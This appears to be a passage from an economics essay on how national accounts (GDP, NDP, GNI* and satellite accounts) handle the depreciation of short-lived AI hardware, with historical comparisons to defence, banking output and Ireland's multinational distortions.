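A data centre's building may stand for decades, but the chips inside can lose most of their value within a few years. Because net domestic product (NDP) subtracts depreciation and GDP does not, NDP should be a better guide to what a boom in short-lived equipment leaves behind. How much better depends on how well statisticians can estimate depreciation and how fast the stock of equipment is growing.

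### How statisticians estimate depreciation

Most firms use their equipment until they scrap it, so there are few sale prices to show how its value falls. Statisticians therefore use the perpetual inventory method. Each year, they take the previous year's value of the stock, subtract a share for ageing and add new investment.

US business investment in computers, for example, was $149 billion in 2023, $179 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025, according to *Private fixed investment*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED). The table assumes an initial stock of $500 billion, depreciation of 30% a year and no price changes.

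| $ billion | Stock at start | Investment | Depreciation | Net investment | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 500 | 149 | 150 | −1 | 499 |
| 2024 | 499 | 179 | 150 | 29 | 528 |
| 2025 | 528 | 271 | 158 | 113 | 641 |

In 2023 the purchases only replaced what had worn out. In 2025 investment rose by $92 billion, but depreciation rose by only $8 billion because most of the stock dated from before the boom.

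BEA assumes that most assets lose a constant percentage of their remaining value each year, because this geometric pattern fits second-hand prices better than equal dollar losses do. BEA calculates the percentage by dividing a number drawn from studies of resale prices by the asset's expected life. For custom software, the number is 1.65 and the life is five years, so the rate is 33%. A $100 custom program is worth $67 after one year and $45 after two. Packaged software, with a three-year life, loses 55% a year.

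The software rates rest on little evidence. BEA chose the service lives by judgement in 1999, and 1.65 is a default for equipment without resale data. For computers, BEA has used resale prices. An older BEA table, *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*, shows that mainframes installed between 1980 and 1994 kept 90% of their value after one year, 49% after three and 17% after five. They lost an average of about 30% a year, the rate in the example above.

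BEA's rate table from the early 2010s has no entry for data centres, and BEA (2025) began to show them separately in its detailed investment tables only in September 2025. The office-building rate of 2.5% is a reasonable stand-in. The next table applies BEA's rates to the $100 million data centre from the previous section, with 30% for servers and the electrical-equipment rate for power and cooling.

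| Item | Cost ($ million) | Annual rate | First-year depreciation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 20 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Servers and chips | 60 | 30% | 18.0 |
| Networking equipment | 10 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Software | 4 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | | 21.2 |

Servers are 60% of the cost but 85% of the depreciation, so almost everything depends on the rate for servers.

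NDP does not subtract every loss in an asset's value. The United Nations' *Chapter 11*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, limits depreciation to physical deterioration, normal obsolescence and normal accidental damage, valued at the average price over the period of an asset of constant quality. Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000. A year later, an identical new chip costs $24,000 and the used one would sell for $20,000, so the owner has lost $10,000. The used chip is worth a sixth less than a new one, so depreciation is a sixth of the year's average price of $27,000, or $4,500. The other $5,500 is a holding loss, which accountants record in a separate account and do not subtract from NDP.

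Depreciation also excludes unforeseen obsolescence. Under the older European rules in *Other Volume Changes in Non-Financial Assets N.E.C. (K.9)*, statisticians record it as a separate change in the value of assets. If a new design unexpectedly made half of all installed AI chips worthless, their owners would be much poorer, but the loss itself would not reduce that year's NDP.

### Asset lives and growth

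Suppose companies buy $100 billion of chips. Depreciation is $16.7 billion a year if accountants write them off evenly over six years, and $33.3 billion a year if they do so over three. The total is the same, and the shorter life only brings the loss forward. If companies bought $100 billion of chips every year, annual depreciation would reach $100 billion after three years with the shorter life and after six with the longer one.

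When purchases keep growing, the assumed life of the hardware has a lasting effect on depreciation as a share of gross investment. Let K be the stock of capital at the start of a year, d its depreciation rate and g its growth rate. Firms must spend dK to replace what has worn out and another gK to expand the stock, so gross investment is (g + d)K. Depreciation's share of gross investment is therefore d/(g + d).

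| Growth of the capital stock | Depreciation rate 15% | Depreciation rate 30% | Depreciation rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 30% a year | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| 10% a year | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the growth and depreciation rates are both 30%, half of investment replaces depreciated capital, and once growth stops, all of it does. NDP therefore corrects GDP least when a boom is fastest, which is when people are most likely to want the correction.

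In the example economy with AI services, GDP doubled from 100 to 200 between Year 1 and Year 10, while household consumption stayed at 80. Depreciation rose from 10 to 70, so NDP rose from 90 to 130. Subtracting depreciation narrows the Year 10 gap between output and consumption from 120 to 50.

The remaining 50 would disappear if the capital stock stopped growing. If firms held investment at 120 and capital depreciated at 30% a year, NDP would fall to 115 in Year 11 and 97 in Year 13, and eventually settle at 80. GDP would stay at 200 throughout. Households would consume 80 every year, both while NDP rose to 130 and while it fell.

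### How long AI chips stay useful

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that technology companies were overstating their profits by writing off AI equipment too slowly. He said the chips had a useful life of two or three years, while the companies assumed five or six in their accounts. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

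American accounting rules give managers some discretion over asset lives, an issue students assess in *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a teaching case from the Darden business school. At the start of 2025 Amazon used that discretion to cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

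The research firm Alpine Macro replied that fears about chip depreciation were overstated. Carpinelli and colleagues also think some of the concern is exaggerated, although they accept that better chips arrive quickly and that intense heat may make existing ones fail sooner. They point out that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and that a fully used rack recovers its cost in about a year. They are more concerned that owners who must keep replacing their equipment will have less cash to distribute, even if every rack makes a profit.

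Burry and the critics could both be partly right, because a chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its value. Suppose a rack rents for $6.6 million in its first year, the lowest quote that Carpinelli and colleagues collected, and the rent then halves every year. In the sixth year it brings in about $0.21 million, which still covers the $0.19 million cost of running it, so the owner keeps it switched on. But the first two years produced 76% of the six years' rent. Writing the rack off evenly over six years would therefore greatly understate the early loss in value, even though six years is the right working life. If electricity or space is scarce, the owner may also replace the rack sooner with a more productive one.

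The main unknown is how fast rents fall. The quotes are October 2025 list prices for new equipment. They show that new racks were scarce and profitable, but not what a three-year-old rack earns. When companies cannot get enough new chips, high rents can also keep old ones in use for a while, so evidence from a shortage may not hold once supply catches up.

Burry's criticism concerns company accounts and bears less directly on NDP, because BEA makes its own estimate of how computers lose value. If a company writes off $100 billion of chips over six years instead of three, its reported profit is about $16.7 billion a year higher for the first three years and $16.7 billion a year lower for the next three, but neither GDP nor NDP changes. However, BEA bases its estimates for computers on how earlier machines aged. If AI chips lose value faster, official depreciation will be too low and NDP too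 high.

### GDP and NDP in practice

Depreciation has recently been roughly a sixth of US GDP, most of it on buildings, ordinary machinery, software and research that have little to do with AI. In the computer example, depreciation rose by $8 billion in 2025, less than 0.03% of GDP. This suggests that the AI boom had barely widened the gap between GDP and NDP by the end of 2025. The effect should grow as the equipment bought since then ages.

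The gap between GDP and NDP is more important to follow when hardware is imported. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, but its depreciation reduces NDP for as long as the company uses it. If a $30,000 imported chip lasts three years, it must add more than $10,000 a year to GDP for NDP to rise.

The computer boom of the 1990s is a useful precedent. Some economists suspected that America's faster growth was partly an illusion, because firms were buying short-lived equipment they would soon have to replace. Oulton (2002) tested this with the US national accounts in *Productivity versus welfare*, a Bank of England working paper.

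| Average annual growth, after inflation | 1990–95 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Gross investment | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Net investment | 4.0% | 11.6% |

Net investment grew faster than gross investment, as the formula predicts when growth in the capital stock speeds up. The average depreciation rate rose as firms bought more computers, but the capital stock grew more slowly than GDP, which roughly offset this. Depreciation therefore stayed flat as a share of GDP. NDP grew only slightly more slowly than GDP over the decade.

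This result is reassuring about the 1990s, but it covers only the years through 2000, before investment slowed. It also depended on the rest of the capital stock growing slowly. AI investment is already a larger share of GDP than telecoms investment was during its boom, and if it keeps growing for several more years, its depreciation will be harder to offset.

The 2025 SNA gives more prominence to net measures such as NDP, which statisticians had long treated as secondary to GDP, mainly because depreciation is hard to estimate. The United Nations' draft introduction calls net measures "conceptually superior" and encourages countries to publish them alongside GDP. A United Nations report on the revision names inflation-adjusted NDP growth as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution on the new standard, *System of National Accounts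 2025* (2025), links the revision to broader measures of wellbeing and sustainability.

The new NDP also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. If a country has a GDP of 100, loses 15 to depreciation and uses up oil reserves worth 5, its NDP is 80, compared with 85 under the older definition. India is considering NDP as a headline measure, according to Alchempro's *NDP vs GDP* (2026). Publishing both figures seems sensible, since GDP better measures how much work and equipment an economy is using, and errors in depreciation estimates affect it much less.

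### Weitzman's theorem

Subtracting depreciation removes the investment needed to maintain the existing capital stock. The remaining investment, such as spending on additional servers, still isn't consumption, so counting it towards welfare needs a separate justification. *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976) gives the best-known one. In Weitzman's model, this year's net product equals a weighted average of consumption in every future year, so a statistician could learn something about future consumption from this year's accounts.

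Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short proof. Let C be consumption, I net investment and p the price of capital measured in consumption goods. Net product is

Y = C + pI

Consumers discount the future at a constant rate r, which is also the interest rate. Under perfect competition, capital must earn that rate, because investors would otherwise buy more of it or sell it. Net investment worth pI therefore raises net product by r × pI a year. Since pI is the part of net product that households do not consume, this gives

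dY/dt = r(Y − C)

Solving the equation forward in time gives the theorem:

Y(t) = r ∫ e^(−r(s−t)) C(s) ds, with the integral running from s = t to infinity

The weights add up to one and are larger for nearer years. If consumption will never change, net product equals consumption and net investment is zero. If consumption will rise, net product exceeds current consumption by the net investment that will make the rise possible.

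In year 10 of the example economy, net product is 130 and consumption is 80. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and firms keep providing 80 of consumption while reinvesting the rest for ten years. Net product grows to about 162. If firms then stop expanding and use the capital to supply households, consumption rises to 162 and stays there. Discounted at 5%, the first ten years have 39% of the total weight and all later years have 61%, so the weighted average of 80 and 162 is 130. In this scenario, the year-10 net product of 130 accurately indicated what households would get on average, even though they were consuming only 80 at the time.

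The theorem also assumes perfect competition, no side effects such as pollution, and a single representative consumer, so it gives no information about who benefits. Its original form leaves out technical progress that does not result from measured investment. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) extends the analysis to include progress that makes labour more productive. Under a formula that Oulton takes from Weitzman's later work, if the interest rate is 5% and the economy grows steadily at 2% a year, one percentage point of it from technical progress, net product captures only three-quarters of the average future consumption it is supposed to measure. If AI greatly speeds up technical progress, NDP could therefore understate future consumption.

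Official NDP also differs from Weitzman's measure in how it adjusts for prices. Suppose firms spend $50 billion on computers in each of two years, while computer prices halve and consumer prices do not change. Official statisticians record twice as much real investment in the second year. Weitzman's measure values investment in terms of consumption goods, so investment stays at $50 billion. Oulton prefers Weitzman's measure for judging welfare because people want computers only for the consumption they make possible. He describes official NDP as a hybrid that measures neither output nor welfare.

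The condition in the proof that matters most for an automated economy comes near the end, where Mukoyama assumes that net product in the distant future, discounted back to today, shrinks towards zero. Suppose the firms in the example economy never switch to serving households, and reinvest every year's gains in machines that make more machines. Consumption stays at 80 for ever, so its weighted average is 80. But net product is still 130 in Year 10, and the part above 80 grows at 5% a year, as fast as discounting reduces it. The discounted value of that part therefore stays at 50, and the theorem fails by that amount.

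This cannot happen in Weitzman's model, because the people who own the capital would not postpone consumption forever. That assumption is reasonable when households control firms and spend the proceeds. It is less reasonable if firms keep their profits and AI systems decide how to invest them, as in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. Market prices would not necessarily show which case holds, since a chip factory can be valuable to its owner because other chip factories will buy its output.

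Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, objects more broadly that the case for net product as an index of welfare is false under some interpretations and very hard to apply under others. Dasgupta would instead measure a country's wealth, valuing each asset at its shadow price, which is its contribution to social wellbeing regardless of its market price. This approach rightly focuses on how to value capital, but statisticians cannot observe shadow prices and would have to forecast what each machine will eventually do for people. Machines that only ever make more machines would have a shadow price of zero, and the example economy's net product in Year 10 would be 80 instead of 130.

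## Earlier disputes over useful output: defence, finance and Ireland

Economists doubted the benefit of some kinds of output long before the AI boom. Disputes over military spending, banking and the Irish subsidiaries of foreign companies all led to proposals for a different measure of total output. The outcomes of those proposals are a guide to what might work for AI.

### Defence, policing and commuting

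Suppose a country's neighbour rearms, and the country responds by spending $10 billion more on its own army. If the new soldiers and arms workers were previously unemployed, GDP rises by $10 billion, although the country is only as safe as it was before its neighbour rearmed.

After the Second World War, Kuznets argued that accountants should not count spending on the army, police and courts as final output. These services maintain the conditions in which people can produce and consume, so he saw their cost as intermediate, like a bakery's fuel. Government services that people use directly, such as schooling and medical care, would still count as final. Official accountants did not accept this and still record defence and policing as government consumption.

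Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, quantified the argument with a Measure of Economic Welfare (MEW). According to Jorgenson (2018), in *Production and Welfare*, they designed it to meet Kuznets's challenge. They started from US gross national product (GNP), which, unlike GDP, counts the income of a country's residents wherever they earn it. They subtracted depreciation and then what they called "regrettable" spending, which gives no direct satisfaction but is needed for something else. This included spending on defence, policing, sanitation, road maintenance and commuting.

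Nordhaus and Tobin gave two reasons for deducting defence. First, no household wants an army for its own sake, and nobody would miss it if there were no risk of war. Second, defence spending measures cost, not security. It rose from $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and they thought it obvious that the value of national security had not risen a hundredfold. They did not claim that the spending was unwise, since people in a hostile world might well be worse off without it, but they thought a welfare measure should show that the world had become more hostile.

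| $ billion at 1958 prices | 1929 | 1945 | 1947 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net national product | 183.6 | 333.3 | 291.6 | 563.1 |
| Defence, policing and similar government spending | −6.7 | −146.3 | −20.8 | −63.2 |
| Commuting and similar private spending | −10.3 | −9.2 | −10.9 | −30.9 |
| Leisure | 339.5 | 450.7 | 466.9 | 626.9 |
| Unpaid work | 85.7 | 152.4 | 159.6 | 295.4 |
| Drawbacks of city life | −12.5 | −18.1 | −19.1 | −34.6 |
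| Services of public capital and household durables | 29.7 | 31.0 | 36.7 | 78.9 |
| Further depreciation and investment needed for growth | −65.4 | −77.5 | −45.4 | −194.5 |
| MEW | 543.6 | 716.3 | 858.6 | 1,241.1 |

Nordhaus and Tobin estimated the drawbacks of city life from the higher incomes people need to stay in densely populated places. The last deduction includes the investment needed for the capital stock to keep pace with population and technology, so MEW is the amount people could consume without reducing what later generations can expect.

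Net national product and MEW diverged most clearly around the end of the war. Between 1945 and 1947, as the United States demobilised, net national product per head fell by 15% while MEW per head rose by 16%. Most of the rise in MEW came from renewed investment. Consumption per head, including leisure and unpaid work, rose by only 1.5%.

From 1929 to 1965, MEW per head rose by 43%, compared with 88% for net national product. Part of the gap arose because regrettable items grew from 8% of GNP to about 15%. But leisure is a far larger item, worth more than all of GNP in 1965, and its value depends on whether technical progress has made an hour of free time more enjoyable. If technical progress had improved neither leisure nor unpaid work, MEW per head would have risen by 19%, and if it had improved both, by 126%. This range is too wide to establish that official figures exaggerated the growth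 in welfare.

The boundary of regrettable spending is also hard to defend. Heating protects people from cold and food protects them from hunger, so deducting everything people buy to avoid something worse would leave little. Nordhaus and Tobin acknowledged this, writing that "maybe all our wants are just regrettable necessities".

### How accountants measure what banks produce

Banks provide many services without charging a fee, such as keeping deposits safe, processing payments and checking whether borrowers are likely to repay. They cover the cost by charging borrowers more interest than they pay depositors. Until 1968 the international standard treated this margin as a transfer and did not count it as output. As a result, banking often appeared to make a loss, according to Assa's *Finance, social value, and the rhetoric of GDP* (2018).

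National accountants now treat banks' interest margin as payment for a service called financial intermediation services indirectly measured (FISIM). A draft of the 2025 SNA calls it "implicit financial services on loans and deposits". The UK Statistics Authority (2025) published comments on the draft in which reviewers pointed out that a bank owes its depositors interest, while the service is only imputed.

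Accountants estimate its value by comparing each interest rate with a reference rate, which should represent the cost of borrowing money with no service attached. Haldane, Brennan and Madouros (2010), in *The Contribution of the Financial Sector*, describe a bank that lends £1,000 at 9% and pays 3% on a £1,000 deposit, when the reference rate is 4%. The borrower pays five percentage points more than the reference rate and so buys £50 of services. The depositor accepts one point less than the reference rate and so buys £10 of services. The table adds a second case with a higher reference rate.

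| | Interest rate | Services if the reference rate is 4% | Services if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 loan | 9% | £50 | £40 |
| £1,000 deposit | 3% | £10 | £20 |
| Total | | £60 | £60 |

The total is £60 in both cases because the bank receives £90 of interest and pays £30. But the reference rate affects GDP. If the borrower is a firm and the depositor is a household, only the depositor's share adds to GDP, because it is final consumption and the firm's share is intermediate consumption. Raising the reference rate from 4% to 5% then doubles the contribution to GDP from £10 to £20, although the bank and its customers do nothing differently.

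National accountants treat homeowners as producers of their own housing, so they record the services banks provide on mortgages as an input to that production. Burgess (2011), in *Measuring financial sector output and its contribution to UK GDP*, explains that most bank lending services to households therefore do not add directly to GDP, though services on credit cards and personal loans do.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Borrower services* (2025) puts the value of the services that American banks and similar lenders implicitly sold to borrowers at $459 billion in 2024, up from $311 billion in 2020.

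### Why bank output rose in the 2008 crisis

In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, shares in the major global banks fell by about half. Yet the value added of British finance, in current prices, grew at its fastest pace on record and reached 9% of the economy. Financial companies' profits before depreciation also rose by a record £5 billion, to £20 billion.

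Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, attributed much of this to the treatment of risk. When banks expect more borrowers to default, they raise interest rates to cover the losses. Suppose the bank in the example therefore raises the rate on its £1,000 loan from 9% to 11%, while the reference rate stays at 4%. Its measured output on the loan rises from £50 to £70, although it does nothing more for the borrower.

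This affected only the current-price figures. To calculate real output, British statisticians held the margin at its base-year level and tracked the stock of loans and deposits, adjusted for general inflation. That method has a different weakness, because larger loans need not involve more work. Burgess notes that the number of mortgage approvals was fairly stable between 2002 and 2007, while the inflation-adjusted stock of mortgages rose by almost 60%. Real financial output grew by 5% in 2008, when GDP fell slightly.

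Haldane and colleagues argued that bearing risk is not in itself production. When a household buys a company's bond, it takes the risk that the company will not repay, and accountants do not count the extra interest it earns for that risk as output. But they do count it when a bank lends to the same company. Suppose a bank lends £100 at 7% when the risk-free rate is 5%, and investors demand 6% on bonds from equally risky companies. The official method records £2 of output, but £1 of that compensates the bank for risk and only £1 pays for its work.

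Haldane and colleagues then considered a bank that misjudges how risky its borrower is. If bonds with the borrower's true risk yield 7%, the bank has earned nothing beyond compensation for risk. A statistician who relied on the bank's assessment would still record £1 of output. Markets as well as banks had underpriced risk for years before the crisis, so using market yields could not fully solve the problem.

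### Proposed corrections and the case for the present rule

In *The Value of Risk*, Basu, Inklaar and Wang (2008) estimated a correction for American banks. Leaving aside an allowance for expected defaults, they divided the interest rate on a loan into a risk-free return, a risk premium and a charge for services. The official method subtracts only the risk-free return from the loan rate, but they also subtracted the risk premium, which they estimated from market securities that matched the loans' risk as closely as possible.

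They found that official figures for 1997 to 2007 overstated imputed bank output by 45% on average and total bank output, including fees, by 21%. GDP was overstated by only 0.3%, partly because bank services to business borrowers cancel out when GDP is calculated. The correction also made the banking figures more plausible, since the official estimates implied that banks were more capital-intensive than oil refineries.

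In *What Is the Value of Bank Output?* (2011), Alon, Fernald and colleagues extended the estimates into the crisis. Corrected bank output fell steeply as the crisis began, while the official measure grew strongly. They also explained that the official method values the same work differently depending on who holds the loan. Suppose a homeowner has a $200,000 mortgage at 6% when the short-term government rate is 3%. If the bank keeps the mortgage, its imputed output is $6,000 a year. If it sells the mortgage to investors and collects the payments for a typical fee of half a percentage point, its output is $1,000 a year.

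Assa goes further and treats finance as a cost to the rest of the economy. If finance accounts for 10 of a GDP of 100, leaving it out gives a total of 90. Treating it as a cost gives 80, because Assa also deducts the 10 from the output of other industries. This changes the shares of income that go to wages and profits. In US figures for 1987 to 2015, with insurance and real estate included in finance, wages average 74% of the reduced total and profits 21%. In the conventional total, the wage share was 56% at the start of the period and 54% at the end.

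According to Capitalism Studies' *Put Out the Fire in GDP*, Assa's total follows employment and median income more closely than GDP does. This is weak evidence that finance is unproductive. Finance earns large profits with relatively few workers, so removing it would probably bring output closer to employment even if its services were valuable. Removing a highly automated hospital could have the same effect. Assa argues that every version of GDP depends on a society's views about what is productive, and does not claim to have found the correct total. Assa mainly recommends that statisticians and journalists state those assumptions openly.

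Burgess defends imputation mainly because GDP would otherwise omit services that customers value. For example, a customer who keeps £500 in a high-street account at 3% when an internet account pays 4.5% gives up £7.50 a year, which is some indication of what the branch is worth to them. Burgess accepts that the UK accounts probably overstated finance before the crisis, but estimates that this added at most about 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 1997 and 2007.

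International experts also kept the rule after reviewing it. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *FISIM* (2013) includes a report by a task force that saw merit in removing default risk from bank output, but doubted that most countries could do so comparably. The task force regarded turning short-term deposits into long-term loans as a service, and warned that excluding it would often make bank output implausibly low. It recommended that countries removing default risk also supply figures that included it. European statisticians had decided in November 2012, after their own tests, to keep default risk in bank output.

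This seems a reasonable compromise for comparing countries' GDP. But comparability does not resolve Haldane's objection, and a government deciding how much to value a large banking sector would learn more from the corrected figures.

### Ireland's modified national income

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that GDP had grown by 26% in 2015, though residents had not become a quarter richer. A few multinationals had moved intellectual property, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries, so the income it earned around the world began to count as Irish output.

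Gross national income (GNI), which subtracts income owed to foreigners, corrects only part of this. Suppose a foreign company moves a patent to its Irish subsidiary, where it earns €100 million a year and loses €60 million through depreciation. Irish GDP rises by €100 million. Accountants calculate the foreign owner's profit after depreciation, so they subtract only €40 million to reach GNI. The other €60 million stays in GNI, although no Irish resident receives it. (This ignores Irish tax on the profit, which does benefit residents.)

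The CSO introduced modified gross national income (GNI\*) on the advice of an expert group to remove such amounts. The 2025 figures come from the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

| 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net income owed abroad, mostly multinationals' profits | −172.4 |
| GNI | 430.0 |
| Depreciation on imported research and traded intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of redomiciled companies | −16.3 |
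| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| GNI* | 334.0 |

Redomiciled companies have moved their legal headquarters to Ireland but belong mostly to shareholders elsewhere. Without the adjustment, the profits they retain would count as Irish income. The aircraft belong to leasing companies based in Ireland, but airlines fly many of them in other countries.

GNI* was 55.4% of GDP in 2025, down from 57.2% in 2024. After inflation, GDP grew by 8.0% and GNI* by 4.7% in 2025, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). Household spending grew by 2.6%, so even GNI* did not closely track consumption that year. In March, The Irish Times' *Domestic economy grew by almost 5% last year* (2026) had reported an earlier estimate of 12.3% for GDP growth and warned that multinationals distort the figure.

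The CSO chose its adjustments to suit Ireland, which makes GNI* hard to compare with other countries' figures. Net national income avoids this problem by subtracting all depreciation from GNI, under rules that every country can apply. It rose 6.2% to €303.8 billion in 2025. The CSO says it closely mirrors GNI*, although it grew faster than GNI* that year. Their similar levels support the case for net measures, especially where companies can move valuable assets between countries. Companies could move trained AI models in the same way, since these are also intellectual property.

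### What could work for AI

The CSO needs to know who owns a company, whether the company moved its headquarters to Ireland, and what kinds of assets it holds. It does not have to decide whether a patent is useful. Statisticians can check these facts about companies, and two working separately should reach similar answers. Nordhaus and Tobin had to decide what people want for its own sake, which is much harder to settle with records. The proposed correction for bank risk is in between, because it uses market prices but requires judgement about which securities match which loans.

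A rule for AI would need to resemble the Irish one. Statisticians could not consistently deduct "data centres that do little for people", because the same servers can do many kinds of work. They could count purchases by companies with no employees separately, but a company could avoid that rule by hiring one person. Ownership, type of buyer and type of asset are safer criteria, though they give only indirect evidence of benefit.

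A clear rule for recording spending on protection against AI-enabled hacking can still fail to show whether the protection works. If attacks become more common and a government spends an extra $1 billion on security, government consumption rises by $1 billion. A company's extra spending on security services nets out as an intermediate input. Statisticians could list both amounts without judging whether either was worthwhile, but they would need data on successful attacks to know whether anyone was safer.

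Past experience also suggests publishing a new figure alongside GDP instead of changing GDP itself. Statisticians have changed GDP many times, but the best-known changes added output, such as bank margins, software and research. When the United States began counting research as investment in 2013, its GDP rose by $560 billion, according to Assa. Proposals to remove output because it does people little good have had less success. The US statistical agency responded to calls for a better welfare measure with a programme called "GDP and Beyond", which adds to the existing accounts (Hulten and Nakamura, 2022, *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*). Separate tables for AI would follow the same approach.

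The disadvantage is that the old figure remains in use. Ireland still compiles GDP under the common European standard, and GDP fell by 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026. Modified domestic demand, which the CSO also adjusts for the effects of multinationals, rose by 0.3%, and household spending rose by 0.8%. Someone abroad who saw only GDP could easily have concluded that Ireland was in a severe recession.

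## Satellite accounts for AI

A satellite account is a separate set of tables, consistent with the national accounts, that isolates or extends one area without changing headline GDP. The United States has satellite accounts for travel, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. BEA estimated that the marine economy made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%. AI has no such account. Several have been proposed, but they are mostly designed to measure the size of AI production rather than who uses it.

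### Building an account from supply and use tables

Highfill and colleagues at BEA describe three steps for turning supply and use tables, which show what each industry makes and who buys it, into a satellite account. Statisticians choose the product categories that belong in the account, estimate how much of each category is relevant, then use the tables to work out the value added, jobs and pay that come from producing the relevant share.

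Suppose an AI account covers computing services, with total output of $200 billion, and software, with $300 billion. Outside data suggest that AI makes up 30% of computing services and 10% of software.

| $ billion | Total output | AI output | Inputs from other producers | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing services | 200 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Software | 300 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 500 | 90 | 33 | 57 |

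The table assumes that AI production uses the same proportion of inputs as the rest of its industry, 40% of output in computing services and 30% in software. This simplifies the calculation but is doubtful, since AI uses unusually large amounts of electricity. The estimated AI shares affect the total even more. If AI made up 20% of software instead of 10%, AI's total value added would be $78 billion, more than a third higher.

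Good data on these shares are scarce. The American tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category solely for AI. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. Nvidia and other chip makers publish their revenue, but they don't always separate American from foreign production. Wage surveys count data scientists and database architects, but many of them do other work too, so their pay might at best provide an upper limit. In a 2019 survey for the National Science Foundation, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but later surveys have not asked about it consistently.

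Any share would also go out of date quickly. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output.

Statisticians must also decide what counts as AI. The US Census Bureau's definition includes predictive analytics and image processing, so it could cover a bank's fraud-detection software as well as a chatbot. Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research. They leave open whether to add the construction of data centres. Satellite accounts can overlap. The same software could count towards both the AI economy and the digital economy, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

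### What BEA has released

In April 2026 the same economists summarised their framework in a policy brief, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), but did not estimate that contribution. They warned that new or changed government surveys would take many years to produce usable data.

Also in April, BEA (2026) published an account of the sources of American growth from 1997 to 2024, compiled with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. BEA used it to examine how AI-related industries had performed, but figures for whole industries include much besides AI.

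In June, BEA's director wrote that before the end of the year the agency would release experimental statistics directly estimating the size of the American AI economy (Arora, 2026). The statistics would cover production through data-centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. BEA now says it released them in 2026, but its statement does not include a figure. The statement uses the term "SI economy", short for super intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The new name does not imply that the statistics cover only superhuman systems.

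An experimental release may not become a regular account. BEA published its first working paper on the digital economy in March 2018 and updated its estimates almost every year afterwards. The latest estimates in BEA's *Digital Economy* date from December 2023 and run through 2022. Highfill and colleagues note that official satellite accounts usually depend on specific funding from Congress or agreements with other agencies.

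### AI as an island

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, uses a different method to produce a full set of figures for the United States. It treats all data centres and AI laboratories as if they were on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services to the human economy, and keeps the models it trains. "AI GDP" is the value of what the island makes minus the value of the inputs it imports.

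Their 2025 estimate starts with the electricity that AI data centres use. They combine this with the characteristics of the installed chips to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by rental prices. This values the year's computing at $219.2 billion, up from $90.5 billion in 2024 and $36.9 billion in 2023.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this computing is used to train models and how much to run them for users (inference). Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split, or $109.6 billion each. They count training as investment, valued at its computing cost. They value AI services at 1.5 times the computing cost of inference, because AI companies also earn a return on their models and the software around them. They set the cost of the labour needed to provide those services at 10% of the inference cost.

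| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Model training | 109.6 |
| AI services (1.5 × 109.6) | 164.4 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The table omits chips because the island imports them and installs them as investment, so the two entries cancel out, as they do for imported servers in US GDP. The total is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines and is less than 1% of US GDP.

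The estimate of AI GDP depends little on the assumption that inference used half of the computing. The same method would give about $273 billion if inference used three-quarters and about $229 billion if it used one-quarter. But the split greatly affects what the figure means, because if inference used one-quarter, nearly three-quarters of AI GDP would be investment in models that might or might not serve people later.

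AI GDP is also a gross measure. Much of a chip's rental value compensates its owner for depreciation, which Korinek and McKelvey do not deduct. If depreciation were half of the $219.2 billion, the island's net product would be about $141 billion.

An ordinary satellite account would include labour, because BEA counts wages as part of an industry's value added. The $11.3 billion of pay in the table would stay in the total, and accountants would add researchers' pay to the value of the models. Korinek and McKelvey exclude human work because they want to measure what AI computation contributes. The rest is mostly income for the owners of chips and models, so AI GDP could grow very large without including any wages.

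### The price index behind 2,600% growth

AI GDP grew by 145% in 2025 at current prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it grew by 2,658% after adjusting for price changes, and they found a similar rate for 2024. Nearly all of the difference between the two 2025 figures comes from how they measure the falling price of AI.

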